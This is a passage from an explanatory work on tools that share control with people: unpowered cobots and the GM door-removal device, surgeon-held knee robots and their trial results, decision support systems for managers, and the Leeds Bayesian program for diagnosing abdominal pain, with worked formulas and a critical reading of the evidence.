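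The computer can also confine the cobot to a line, as if it were on a rail. The inventors called this path mode. In every mode, the user pushes the cobot and the computer can only change its direction.

### Steering along a curved wall

To follow a curved wall, the computer has to turn the wheel at the right rate. In 1999 Peshkin and Colgate, in *Cobots*, gave the rule:

$$\omega = \frac{u}{r}$$

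Here $\omega$ is the steering rate in radians per second, $u$ is the rolling speed, and $r$ is the radius of the curve at that point. If a worker pushes the cobot at 0.5 metres per second along a curve with a radius of 2 metres, the steering rate must be 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 radians per second, or about 14 degrees per second. On a tighter curve with a radius of 0.5 metres, the same speed requires 1 radian per second.

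Under this rule, the worker sets the pace. If the worker slows to 0.1 metres per second on the 2-metre curve, the steering rate drops to 0.05 radians per second. If the worker stops, it drops to zero. Small errors would gradually carry the cobot off the curve, so in practice the computer also needs to measure the cobot's position and correct the steering.

A conventional robot must use motors to create a virtual wall. If a worker pushes against the wall with 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load, the motors must push back with equal force. They must also react quickly, or the wall will feel soft or rough. With a cobot, the floor supplies this force through the wheel, so the steering motor can be small. Peshkin and Colgate used in-line skate wheels and reported walls that could withstand well over 100 pounds of force (about 450 newtons). They said a user could easily mistake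 such a wall for a well-greased rail.

A unicycle cobot can move only along the line of its wheel, so its computer must make it seem free, while a conventional robot can already move in several directions and its computer must prevent some of those movements. Peshkin and Colgate argued that the cobot's built-in constraint gives it good walls, which are hard to produce convincingly with a conventional robot.

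A cobot without a drive motor can still cause an accident. A steering fault cannot set a load in motion, but it could send a moving load in the wrong direction. A heavy load also keeps rolling for a while after the worker stops pushing.

The inventors also built Scooter, a three-wheeled cobot that needs no rails and can control which way a load faces as well as where it goes. Its wheels can roll together only if they are all turning around the same point. The computer can misalign them to act as a brake, so Scooter can stop a person as well as redirect one.

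This limits the worker's final say. The worker decides every movement within the permitted area, but whoever programmed the virtual walls decided where that area ends, and a worker with a good reason to go further cannot simply push harder. The inventors intended people to lean on the walls as they would on a ruler, and described them as "fixtures to be exploited, not barriers to be avoided", which is fair if the walls are in the right place.

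Wheels on a floor don't work for a robot arm because its joints rotate. For arms, Peshkin and Colgate replaced the wheel with a continuously variable transmission, which links the speeds of two joints in an adjustable ratio. A wheel similarly links speeds in two directions. At a steering angle $\beta$, the sideways speed equals the forward speed multiplied by $\tan\beta$, so the two are equal at 45 degrees. Their first transmission pressed rollers against a sphere, and turning some of the rollers changed the ratio between the joints.

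### Taking a door off a car

General Motors built an industrial cobot to take the doors off newly painted car bodies before workers assembled the interior. Because of the way the body panels curve, a door has to come off along a particular path, which workers found hard to follow by hand without damaging the paint. Other parts of the job still needed human dexterity, so Peshkin and Colgate did not think the company should fully automate it.

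The division of control changes during the job:

| Phase | What the worker does | What the cobot does |
|---|---|---|
| Lining up with the car | Moves the device into position | Turns it to match the angle of the body |
| Closing in on the door | Pushes the device to the point where it can grip the door | Provides a virtual wall near the rocker panel, the strip of body below the door, to prevent a collision |
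| Taking the door off | Pushes and sets the speed | Keeps the door on its escape path |
| Crossing the walkway | Chooses the route and the angle | Steers wherever the worker pushes |
| Lining up with the door rack | Moves the device into position | Turns it to match the angle of the rack |

The worker needs only a few pounds of force to move the device. Peshkin and Colgate expected the guidance to prevent injuries, and thought it might often help more than extra power would. Pushing a load forwards mainly uses the large muscles of the lower body, but steadying it or moving it sideways uses the upper body and back, which are easier to injure. A virtual wall does much of the steadying.

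This argument is plausible, but the two inventors gave no measurements of injuries, scratched doors or working time. The evidence from outside their team mostly shows that carmakers were interested. IndustryWeek reported that General Motors was testing two prototypes in its laboratory and that Ford was evaluating another. Steve St. Angelo, who directed assembly development at General Motors, hoped for improvements in safety, quality and output, and had an ageing workforce in mind. These tests show that the companies took the problem seriously, but not that the machines worked better than what the workers already had. Rosenberg's experiments offer some indirect support because people moved faster with guides, but they were moving a small peg, and nobody measured the strain on their backs.

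### Robots that the surgeon holds

Peshkin and Colgate also proposed cobots for surgery, where smooth movement would preserve the surgeon's sense of touch. But the hands-on robots that surgeons adopted for knee replacement have motors. The surgeon moves the arm by hand, while the motors guide the cutting tool or resist when it is about to leave the planned area.

A common way to program this guidance is to split the surgeon's push into two parts, one along a preferred direction and one across it. The robot then moves the tool at a velocity of

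$$v = k\,(f_{\parallel} + c\,f_{\perp})$$

Here $f_{\parallel}$ is the force along the preferred direction and $f_{\perp}$ is the force across it. The constant $k$ determines how readily the tool moves, and $c$, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how strict the guidance is. Suppose the surgeon pushes with 4 newtons along the planned cut and 3 newtons across it, and that $k$ is 10 millimetres per second for each newton:

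- If $c$ is 1, there is no guidance. The tool moves at 40 millimetres per second along the cut and 30 across it.
- If $c$ is 0.1, it moves at 40 along the cut and only 3 across it. The surgeon can still leave the line, but has to push much harder to do it quickly.
- If $c$ is 0, the tool cannot leave the line at all.

The value of $c$ therefore determines how much control the surgeon keeps over the path. The robot can use the same method to keep a tool inside a region instead of on a line. The surgeon moves freely in the middle, and near the edge the robot reduces only the part of the push that points outwards.

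If the surgeon stops pushing, both forces are zero and the tool stays still. A cobot stays still because it has no drive motor, whereas a motorised surgical robot does so only if its sensors and software are working properly.

### Did the surgical robots help patients?

Engineers and surgeons at Imperial College London ran an early randomised trial of such a robot in 2003 and published it in 2006. Acrobot, short for "Active Constraint Robot", follows the surgeon's actions but keeps the movement within a predefined volume, as The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate* explained. The trial included 27 patients who needed partial replacements of 28 knees in total, and surgeons operated on 13 knees with the robot and 15 conventionally.

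The main question was how closely the angle between the thigh and shin bones, viewed from the front, matched the surgeon's plan. All 13 knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees of the plan, compared with 6 of the 15 in the conventional group. The robot operations took about ten minutes longer, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*, a review of the field.

This is a large difference for such a small trial. But the measure shows how faithfully the surgeon carried out a plan, which is what the robot was built to improve. It does not show that the plan was right or that the patient could walk better.

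Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012), in *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee*, went back to the same patients and scored 11 knees from each group on pain and function. On the Knee Society scale, which goes up to 200, the robot group averaged 183 and the conventional group 138. The robot group also did better on two other scales. By then, surgeons had replaced three knees in the conventional group because of pain and one in the robot group after an injury. The comparison left these knees out, which probably made the conventional group look better than it was.

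These results are encouraging, but they come from the team that developed the robot and are based on 22 knees. Henckel and colleagues also used a statistical test meant for matched pairs to compare two separate groups. A few unusually bad results in a group of 11 could account for much of the difference.

Later studies used the Mako robot, now the most widely used system for knee replacement. In an early pilot study of partial replacements in Philadelphia, surgeons set the backward slope of the shin bone with a typical error of 1.9 degrees using the robot and 3.1 degrees using ordinary instruments. A randomised trial with 139 patients also found that the robot improved accuracy and some aspects of how patients walked. *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017) analysed that trial further.

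The largest test so far, RACER-Knee, had less favourable results. This trial of total knee replacement with Mako involved 339 patients, 33 surgeons and 10 British hospitals. *RACER Information for Participants*, a University of Warwick leaflet, explained that the surgeon holds the robotic arm and "always remains in control". Neither the patients nor the people who assessed them knew which operations had used the robot.

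The researchers published the results in August 2026. The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when people are less aware of their artificial joint in daily life. HealthDay's *Robotic Arm-Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026) reports average scores after a year of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After adjustment, conventional surgery scored 1.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower. A large benefit from the robot is therefore unlikely, at least in the first year.

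Surgeons were again more precise with the robot, and serious complications were equally common in both groups. But the robot added an average of 10.5 minutes and about £950 to each operation, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. Stryker, which makes Mako, paid the extra costs of the robotic operations but took no part in the analysis. The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, so they may still find a difference in how long the joints last.

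*Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (2025) combined earlier studies and was more positive. RACER-Knee deserves more weight on this question because it assigned patients at random and kept them from knowing which operation they had. People who know a robot helped with their operation may judge their knee differently.

Edward Davis, one of the two surgeons who led RACER-Knee, suggested that precision had not helped because surgeons need to better understand the ideal position for an artificial knee and how it varies from patient to patient. How much a robot can help by keeping a surgeon within 2 degrees of the plan depends on how good the plan is. Surgeons still use the robots in about 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

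### What became of the cobot

Peshkin and Colgate set up a company to sell their invention. It was called Collaborative Motion Control in 1999, and Northwestern Engineering later referred to it as Cobotics. The American toolmaker Stanley Works eventually bought the company.

General Motors wanted the machine to take the weight of the parts as well as guide the worker. Akella compared this to power steering, which makes driving easier but leaves the driver in charge. Unlike the first cobots, later ones supplied a limited amount of force themselves. Colgate said that the inventors had considered powerful motors but "decided it was too dangerous".

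Other manufacturers then used the word "cobot" for a motor-driven arm that can work near people without a fence. Unlike the original cobot, which could not drive itself into anyone however badly its software failed, this arm can start moving by itself. Its safety depends on limits to its force and speed, on sensors that slow or stop it when someone comes close, or on a mode in which a person guides it by hand. Because the arm could hit someone, its makers have to show that a collision would not cause serious harm.

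The main safety standard for industrial robots no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". In February 2025 the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robots installed in factories. The new edition applies the word "collaborative" only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. In Packaging News' *What's in a name*, Rosanne Jessop of the safety company Pilz pointed out that a manufacturer can put the same robot behind a fence or in an open space, which changes only the application.

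This makes sense as a safety rule because nobody can certify an arm alone as safe to work beside. An arm that moves slowly and gently may be harmless when it carries a sponge but dangerous when it carries a blade. The companion standard for the robots themselves still sorts them by force, however. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two classes of robot among the changes, along with a test of the maximum force that a robot in the first class can exert.

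The United States adopted both parts in September 2025. The industry association A3 (2025) called the result the biggest advance in safety requirements for industrial robots in over a decade. The American version also includes guidance on collaborative applications that used to be in a separate document. ISO 10218-2 does not cover medical robots, so these rules do not apply to a robot that a surgeon holds.

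Most of today's cobots do not guide a person's hands. *What Are Cobots?*, from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, ranks the ways people and robots can work together without a fence between them. At the lowest level, they have separate workspaces. At the next, they share a space but take turns. Above that, they work on the same task at the same time, and at the highest level the robot adapts to the person's movements as they happen. The first two levels are the most common. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency, likewise describes most current uses as people and robots working side by side, independently or in sequence.

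Reliable counts are hard to find, but Helmut Schmid, a manager at the cobot maker Universal Robots, estimated in Elektroniknet's *How collaborative are cobots really* that at most 20 to 30% of applications were truly collaborative. This is one manager's guess, though his company had little reason to understate the figure. Companies often buy cobots for other reasons, including their low cost and because they are easy to install and move to another job. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* notes that many cobots work where nobody needs to interact with them directly, and that a traditional industrial robot could sometimes do the job instead.

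## What did decision support systems do for managers?

While engineers at MIT worked on robot arms, researchers at its business school were trying to get managers to use computers at all. Companies had been buying computers since the mid-1950s, mostly for routine data processing such as payroll. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) complained that very few of these systems had changed how managers made decisions. They thought this was mainly because nobody had worked out which decisions a computer could help with.

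The systems they wanted became known as decision support systems, interactive programs that supply data and models for decisions that still need a person's judgement. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* credits the first use of the term to the journal version of their paper, published later in 1971. But *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* (Scott Morton and Stephens, 1968) had already used the term "decision-support systems". Michael Scott Morton had earlier called them "management decision systems". He recalled in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* (2007) that he changed the name after two colleagues started a company with that name. He also liked that the new name didn't limit the idea to managers.

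### Which decisions need a manager?

Gorry and Scott Morton classified decisions in two ways. The first, from Robert Anthony, divides managers' work by its purpose. Operational control means getting particular tasks done, management control means making sure the organisation uses its resources well, and strategic planning means setting its goals and policies. The second came from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems. A decision is structured if someone has worked out a definite procedure for it, and unstructured if it is new, hard to define, or important enough to deserve individual treatment.

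| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Processing a customer's order; reordering stock | Explaining why costs differ from the budget; short-term forecasting | Choosing a mix of oil tankers; locating a factory |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines; managing the costs and timing of a project | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Buying another company; planning new products |

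The importance of a decision does not determine how structured it is. An oil company could largely settle the make-up of its tanker fleet with a simulation, while a workshop supervisor still needed judgement to schedule the next day's jobs.

Simon also divided each decision into three phases, which he called intelligence (noticing that something needs a decision), design (working out the options) and choice (picking one). A decision is fully structured only if there is a procedure for all three. Reordering stock is the standard example. A common formula for how much to order is

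$$Q = \sqrt{\frac{2DK}{h}}$$

where $D$ is the number of items sold in a year, $K$ is the cost of placing an order, and $h$ is the cost of keeping one item in stock for a year. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 lamps a year, or about 20 a week. Each order costs $10 to place, and each lamp costs $2 a year to store. The best order size is then the square root of 10,000, which is 100 lamps. If delivery takes two weeks, the shop should reorder when it has 40 left. A computer can notice that stock has fallen to 40, calculate the quantity and place the order, so an ordinary reorder leaves nothing for a manager to decide.

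Many decisions are semi-structured: one or two of the phases have no procedure. Gorry and Scott Morton wanted the computer to handle the structured phases and the manager to handle the rest. For example, if a problem is hard to spot but easy to solve, the manager and the computer can look for it together, and the computer can then solve it alone. If none of the phases has a procedure, the computer can only provide data and display it usefully.

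Gorry and Scott Morton expected this division to change. Reordering stock had once been a skilled job for a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better than most people for standard items. They expected that building support systems would speed up such changes, because designers have to study how a manager decides and may find rules they can program. They did not expect managers to run out of problems, since "for every one we solve there are ten to turn our attention to".

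Ginzberg and Stohr's *Decision Support Systems* (1982) defined the field as covering situations where it is "not possible or not desirable" to automate the whole decision. This is a little broader than the view that managers keep a decision only because nobody yet knows how to write it down as a procedure. "Not desirable" includes reasons that better programs would not remove, such as wanting a particular person to be responsible for the result.

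### Planning washing machines at Westinghouse

Scott Morton had tested the idea in the mid-1960s for his doctorate at Harvard. He was a teaching assistant to John Dearden, who, as Scott Morton remembered it, had argued in an article that managers should never use computers for management. Scott Morton strongly disagreed and persuaded the manufacturer Westinghouse to let him try it.

Every month, the marketing manager, production manager and president of the company's laundry equipment division had to agree on how many washing machines and dryers to make. They had to balance expected demand, planned promotions, existing stock and the factory's capacity, both for each model and colour and for the total. A plan could look right for each model and still add up to more than the factory could produce. The managers had been working this out by hand, which limited how many plans they could compare.

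Westinghouse took delivery of a display terminal in the spring of 1966. It had a keyboard and a light pen, which a manager could point at the screen to choose data or request a calculation. A telephone line connected it to two large Univac computers. The planning process then worked roughly like this:

1. A program made a first forecast of sales.
2. The marketing manager adjusted it for promotions and for what competitors were doing, while the production manager contributed knowledge of the factory and its workforce.
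3. The managers suggested a plan, and the computer showed its effects, often as a graph of running totals.
4. They changed the plan and looked again, until they had one they could accept.

A complicated display took about ten seconds to produce, while Licklider's imaginary commander had to wait a week for an answer. The data were at least a week old, but that was recent enough for a monthly plan.

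Scott Morton and Stephens found changes in all three of Simon's phases. The managers browsed the data and discovered more problems, and the graphs made trends easier to see. They tried plans on the screen, so they considered more of them and spent much less time arguing about what each would probably do. They also had less need for a staff analyst to interpret the figures and mediate between departments. As they got used to the system, they asked for more complex models and, where possible, programs that would find the best plan.

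The study shows that the system changed how three managers worked, but not that it improved their plans. Scott Morton and Stephens reported no figures for unsold stock, shortages or profit, and they had helped to develop the system they were describing. Scott Morton later said his research had established major benefits for both decisions and the process of making them. The 1968 paper gives good reason to believe the claim about the process.

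### A model that a manager will trust

John Little, another MIT researcher, began his 1970 paper, *Models and Managers*, by complaining that managers practically never used the models that management scientists built for them. Little (2004) called it "a protest paper" in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*. Published models often left out things that managers could control, or important effects that were hard to measure. Managers who did not understand a model tended to reject it and go back to thinking about one factor at a time.

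Little proposed a "decision calculus", a set of procedures that uses both data and a manager's judgement. He thought a model for managers should be:

- Simple, so that it is easy to understand.
- Robust, so that it is hard to get absurd answers from it.
- Easy to control, so that the user knows what inputs would produce a particular answer.
- Adaptive, so that the user can adjust it as new information arrives.
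- Complete on important issues, even if this means using a manager's estimate where there are no data.
- Easy to communicate with, so that the user can change an input and quickly see the result.

His example was a program for setting a brand's advertising budget. In its simplest form, the manager gives the brand's current market share and the amount of advertising needed to maintain it. The manager then estimates how far the share would fall in one period without any advertising, how high it could rise with unlimited advertising, and what it would be with 50% more than the maintenance level. The program fits a curve to the answers:

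$$s = s_{\min} + (s_{\max} - s_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\gamma}}{\delta + a^{\gamma}}$$

Here $s$ is the market share, $a$ is the amount of advertising, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the manager's lowest and highest estimates. The program calculates $\gamma$ and $\delta$ so that the curve passes through the other two points.

Suppose a brand has 20% of the market, and its manager thinks the share would fall to 10% without advertising and could never exceed 30%. The manager also expects 50% more advertising to raise it to 24%. Setting $a$ to 1 at the maintenance level gives a $\delta$ of 1 and a $\gamma$ of about 2.1. The curve predicts that doubling the advertising would raise the share to about 26%. The first 50% increase gains four percentage points, but a second increase of the same size gains only about two and may not be worth the money.

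This model is robust because the predicted share stays between 10% and 30%, however much advertising the manager enters. It is also easy to understand because its main assumptions are the manager's own, but its predictions can be no better than those assumptions. If extra advertising does little for the brand but the manager assumes it does a lot, the program will give a precise-looking recommendation to spend more.

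Marshall Fisher, who built models for deliveries and retail stock, told Little that his experience supported keeping models simple. Most of his failures came when he gave managers sophisticated programs whose workings they couldn't see. The managers were responsible for the results and would not act on recommendations they did not understand. Complex programs worked well when they ran without a manager, for example to plan delivery routes overnight. Fisher also found that managers who had used a simple model for a while sometimes tired of looking after it, and by then they understood what they wanted well enough to automate the decision.

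### Did people make better decisions?

Little lists two field experiments in which people made better decisions with models that included their own estimates. In one, Fudge and Lodish (1977) tested CALLPLAN, a program that helps salespeople decide how much time to spend on each customer. They matched 20 United Airlines salespeople in pairs, and one member of each pair used the program. After six months, the users' sales were about 8% higher than their counterparts'. The experiment measured actual sales on the job, although ten pairs is a small sample.

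Laboratory results were less consistent. One experiment also found that such models improved decisions. But in two sets of experiments by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin, people using a model based on their own estimates did worse on average than people without one. This is the danger with a decision calculus, although Little does not say how much of the loss came from bad estimates.

The wider evidence on decision support systems is moderately favourable. *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) summarises a 1988 review by Sharda and colleagues of laboratory studies that used computer simulations. Such experiments usually compare a group that uses a decision support system with a group that does the same task without one. In the reviewed studies, the main measure was often each group's profit in a simulated business.

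| Result for people using a decision support system | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Higher profits | 6 |
| No significant difference | 5 |
| Worse performance | 1 |

Two of the studies found that the systems made people slower, and two found that they did not make people more confident in their decisions. Counting studies does not measure the size of the benefit, and small experiments can easily miss a real benefit. Still, of the seven studies that found a difference, only one found that people did better without the system.

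These experiments may not reveal much about the decisions Gorry and Scott Morton cared about most. To score people's decisions, a researcher needs a clear measure of a good result. Konsynski and colleagues point out that a problem that has such a measure is arguably structured, and so outside the field. Nobody can easily run the same company twice, with and without a computer, to find out whether it should have bought a competitor.

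### Who used the systems, and for what?

Many companies adopted computer models for financial planning. *State of the Art of Research in Management Support Systems* (Scott Morton, 1983) describes a survey of 237 firms, 53% of which had financial modelling systems. Users said they could do more analysis, ask "what if" questions and make better decisions. The biggest barriers were cost and the lack of someone in the company to champion a model. The survey relied on users' opinions of their own decisions, which may be too generous, but Scott Morton noted that few other researchers had asked users anything.

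Thomas Naylor, who studied corporate planning, wrote in 1982 that decision support systems existed "primarily in the minds of academic visionaries", according to *Longitudinal Author Cocitation Mapping* (Eom, 2016). He objected that the field had no formal theory. But companies could use computers for planning without one, since Naylor had also reported that 73% of 1,881 corporations were using planning models by 1976.

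Outside financial planning, firms used decision support most consistently for day-to-day operations. Decades after the first systems, the vast majority of firms still had none for their more abstract problems. Many of the best-known systems helped specialists with decisions they made repeatedly. Ginzberg and Stohr mention one that insurance underwriters used when renewing policies and another for people who managed investments at banks. Thomas Gerrity, Scott Morton's first doctoral student at MIT, designed the second. Its users were often called "portfolio managers", but they chose investments rather than running an organisation.

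Gerrity's method also shows that a support system can reflect its designer's view of how people should make decisions. Stabell (1975), in *Design and Implementation of Decision Support Systems*, explains that the method compares how people make a decision with how they ideally should, and aims to close the gap. The investment managers still had the final say.

Few people used a computer the way the Westinghouse managers had. Some gave their questions to a trained operator. Others ran a few calculations, studied the results for hours or days, and then came back to the system. Senior executives rarely used the systems at all. Ginzberg and Stohr thought this made sense because an executive's staff usually compare the options and recommend one for the executive to approve, so the staff are the ones who need the program. The executive has the final say but may never see the alternatives that the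 staff tried and rejected.

Open-ended decisions were the hardest to support. Ginzberg and Stohr argued that a program can help only if someone can specify at least some of the data or calculations that a decision needs. This is easy for renewing an insurance policy and hard for planning an entirely new product. Gorry and Scott Morton had directed designers towards the decisions where managers most needed help, but these were often the decisions computers could help with least. Konsynski and colleagues add that researchers concentrated on helping managers choose between options and did less to help them find problems or think of new options.

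Spreadsheets did much more to bring models to managers. VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston invented in 1978, let people build their own models on a personal computer without a programmer. By 1992, Konsynski and colleagues were reporting the opposite concern to Little's, that people were using too many models without understanding them.

Managers often used other models without noticing them. From the late 1970s, supermarket checkouts produced huge amounts of sales data, which specialist companies processed and sold to manufacturers. To estimate how much a promotion had increased sales, these companies had to model what customers would have bought without it. Little observed that managers tended to call these estimates "data" and not to realise that a model had produced them. Managers could still reject a recommendation based on the estimates, but were unlikely to question assumptions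 they did not know about.

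## Did computer diagnosis help surgeons treat abdominal pain?

Researchers who tested decision-support systems for managers seldom had a right answer to check a decision against. Surgeons who treat sudden abdominal pain usually get one within days, because they either operate and see the cause or watch the pain go away. This made abdominal pain a good test of whether a computer's advice improves a professional's decisions. In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program to diagnose such pain and tested it in a series of trials. Other researchers argued about the results for decades.

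Deciding whether to operate is difficult because either mistake can harm the patient. If a surgeon waits too long, an inflamed appendix can perforate, or burst, and spread infection through the abdomen. If a surgeon operates too readily, the patient may have an unnecessary laparotomy, an operation that opens the abdomen. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, reported that about 25% of laparotomies found nothing that needed surgery, while delays could lead to perforation rates of 20%.

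### From a form to a list of probabilities

The Leeds system worked in four steps:

1. The doctor examined the patient and filled in a form with about 36 items on the history of the pain and the physical examination.
2. A research assistant entered the answers into the computer. In later versions doctors could do this themselves.
3. The program compared the answers with records of earlier patients and printed a probability for each of seven diagnoses.
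4. The doctor read the list and decided what to do.

Six of the seven diagnoses were diseases: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, an inflamed pancreas, a perforated ulcer, and diverticular disease, which affects small pouches in the wall of the bowel. The seventh, non-specific abdominal pain, meant pain with no apparent cause, which usually settles by itself. The seven diagnoses covered 97% of the patients in the first trial.

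Hasman recalled in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999) that the team first checked whether different doctors interpreted each item on the form in the same way. They dropped the items that doctors interpreted too differently and defined the rest exactly. They also tested whether they could use experienced clinicians' estimates of the probabilities instead of collecting patient records. The Leeds program was significantly less accurate with these estimates than with real data, although Little's advertising model relied on a manager's estimates in the same way.

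The designers compared the computer to a stethoscope. Sometimes a stethoscope confirms what the doctor already believes. Sometimes the sounds are unclear or conflict with the rest of the examination, and the doctor can disregard them. In other cases they prompt the doctor to look for more evidence, which leads to the right diagnosis. Nobody thinks the stethoscope makes the diagnosis, and the designers saw no reason to think a computer would take over the doctor's role either. They left treatment entirely to the doctor.

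Comparing the Leeds computer to a stethoscope fairly describes who had authority, but the computer did more of the diagnosis. A stethoscope only transmits a sound, which the doctor has to interpret. The computer weighed all the findings together, which is a large part of what doctors mean by diagnosis. The designers chose this task because their earlier studies had shown that doctors were relatively weak at it.

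### Two diagnoses and two findings

The program weighed the findings using Bayes' theorem, which combines how common each disease is with how often it produces those findings. Spicer (1980) pointed out in *Test reduction* that medical students already learn the first part as the maxim "common things commonly occur".

Suppose the only possible diagnoses are appendicitis and non-specific pain. The doctor checks whether the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen and whether the abdominal muscles tense under the doctor's hand, which is called guarding. The first row of the table uses the proportions from the 1971 Leeds trial, and the other figures are invented.

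| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 36% | 64% |
| How many of them have pain that moved | 70% | 20% |
| How many of them have guarding | 80% | 25% |

For a patient with both findings, the program multiplies down each column. Appendicitis gets 0.36 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.2016, and non-specific pain gets 0.64 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0320. The probability of appendicitis is its share of the total:

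$$P(\text{appendicitis} \mid \text{both findings}) = \frac{0.2016}{0.2016 + 0.0320} \approx 0.86$$

The two findings raise the probability from 36% before the examination to 86%. The real program did the same calculation with seven columns and many more rows.

Multiplying 0.70 by 0.80 assumes that the two findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, having one finding makes the other no more or less likely. Only then is the result, 56%, the share of appendicitis patients with both findings. Many medical findings are not independent. Rigidity of the abdomen, for instance, is so close to guarding that some doctors might not regard it as a separate sign. In the example, guarding alone gives a 64% probability of appendicitis. If the doctor also enters rigidity, and it occurs in exactly the same patients, the program multiplies by the same figures again and the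 probability rises to 85%, even though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient.

Bland (2015), in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, considers it most unlikely that symptoms are ever truly independent in practice. The designers of such programs assumed independence because they would otherwise have needed to know how often each disease produces each complete pattern of findings. Spicer calculated that de Dombal's items could generate about 10<sup>17</sup> patterns, when there were only about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> people then in the world.

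Assuming that findings are independent often does little harm. Spicer's data, from Northwick Park Hospital in London, show how often each combination of three findings occurred in patients who did and did not need to be in hospital. For patients with severe, worsening pain and guarding, the actual counts give a 96% probability of needing admission. Treating the findings as independent gives 99%, which is too high, but the doctor would admit the patient either way. Spicer explained that the method works as long as it ranks the diagnoses correctly, even if the probabilities are wrong. However, a doctor who takes the printed percentage literally could still be misled.

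In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher developed a method that identifies the most relevant symptoms for each disease and does not treat them as independent. The CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, compared it with the simple method on data from 6,387 patients in Edinburgh. The simple method was right in 74% of cases, and Gammerman and Thatcher's more realistic method in 65%. A likely reason is that even thousands of patients are too few to show how often each combination of symptoms occurs.

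### The computer against the surgeons

The Leeds team ran their first trial from January to December 1971 on a surgical unit at the city's General Infirmary. They included 304 emergency patients whose pain had begun within the past week. For each patient, they entered into the computer the registrar's findings from the first examination. The registrar was a surgeon in training. The team withheld the computer's output from the doctors so that it would not influence treatment. Afterwards they compared each diagnosis with the final one, which often came from an operation.

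| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| The most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| The computer | 91.8% |

Ten of the computer's 25 errors were almost unavoidable. Eight patients had conditions that were not on its list, and for two others the doctors could not agree on what findings to enter.

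The difference mattered most for appendicitis. The computer identified 84 of the 85 patients who had it, and the senior clinicians identified 75. The clinicians classed six of the ten they missed as having non-specific pain, and those six waited more than eight hours for surgery. They also diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, a mistake the computer made six times. More than 20 patients had laparotomies that found nothing. A surgeon might write down "appendicitis" as a precaution, since an unnecessary operation is usually less dangerous than a burst appendix. Such caution could explain some of the 27 false alarms, but not the six delays.

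The comparison, if anything, favored the senior clinicians, who often saw the patient some hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. But since no doctor saw the program's output, the trial could only show that the program was more accurate than the surgeons in Leeds. It did not test whether surgeons would make better decisions with the program's help, or whether they would ignore its correct diagnoses and accept its mistakes.

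In 1974 the team published a further report with more emphasis on the doctors, whose own diagnoses had improved during the trial and fallen back after it ended. If they had become better diagnosticians, the improvement should have lasted. Perhaps they had worked more carefully because someone was recording and checking their diagnoses, or because they had to collect the same findings from every patient. Either explanation would mean that a hospital could get some of the benefit without a computer.

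### Eight hospitals

By the mid-1980s the program could run on desktop machines such as the Apple IIe, using data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a test of the program in eight English hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. This time the doctors could see the output. The researchers compared 4,075 patients from before the system arrived with 12,662 from afterwards.

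| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had already perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients put at risk by a bad decision, such as delaying necessary surgery for a day | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Laparotomies that found nothing also fell, from 313 a year to 174. The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the other improvements were too large for that. Adams and colleagues estimated that if every hospital did as well, the NHS would save about £5 million a year in direct costs. The equipment cost £2,500 per system, plus £500 a year for maintenance.

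The program itself was much less accurate than in 1971. Its first choice was right for 68.2% of the patients for whom the hospitals used it and knew the final diagnosis. The researchers thought this was understandable, because registrars had supplied the findings in the first trial and less senior doctors did so in this one. The program's calculation depends on the findings the doctor reports, so missing a sign can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

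In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups that received different kinds of help. Using the paper form alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%, and using both the form and the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the form alone. When doctors also received feedback on their past performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

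Some of the improvement may have come from getting doctors to commit to a diagnosis. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients who got no diagnosis from the first doctor fell from 14% to 2%. If doctors correctly diagnosed half of those extra patients, this alone would explain six percentage points of the improvement in the first diagnosis. Having to name a likely cause could well help a doctor think, but it doesn't require calculating probabilities.

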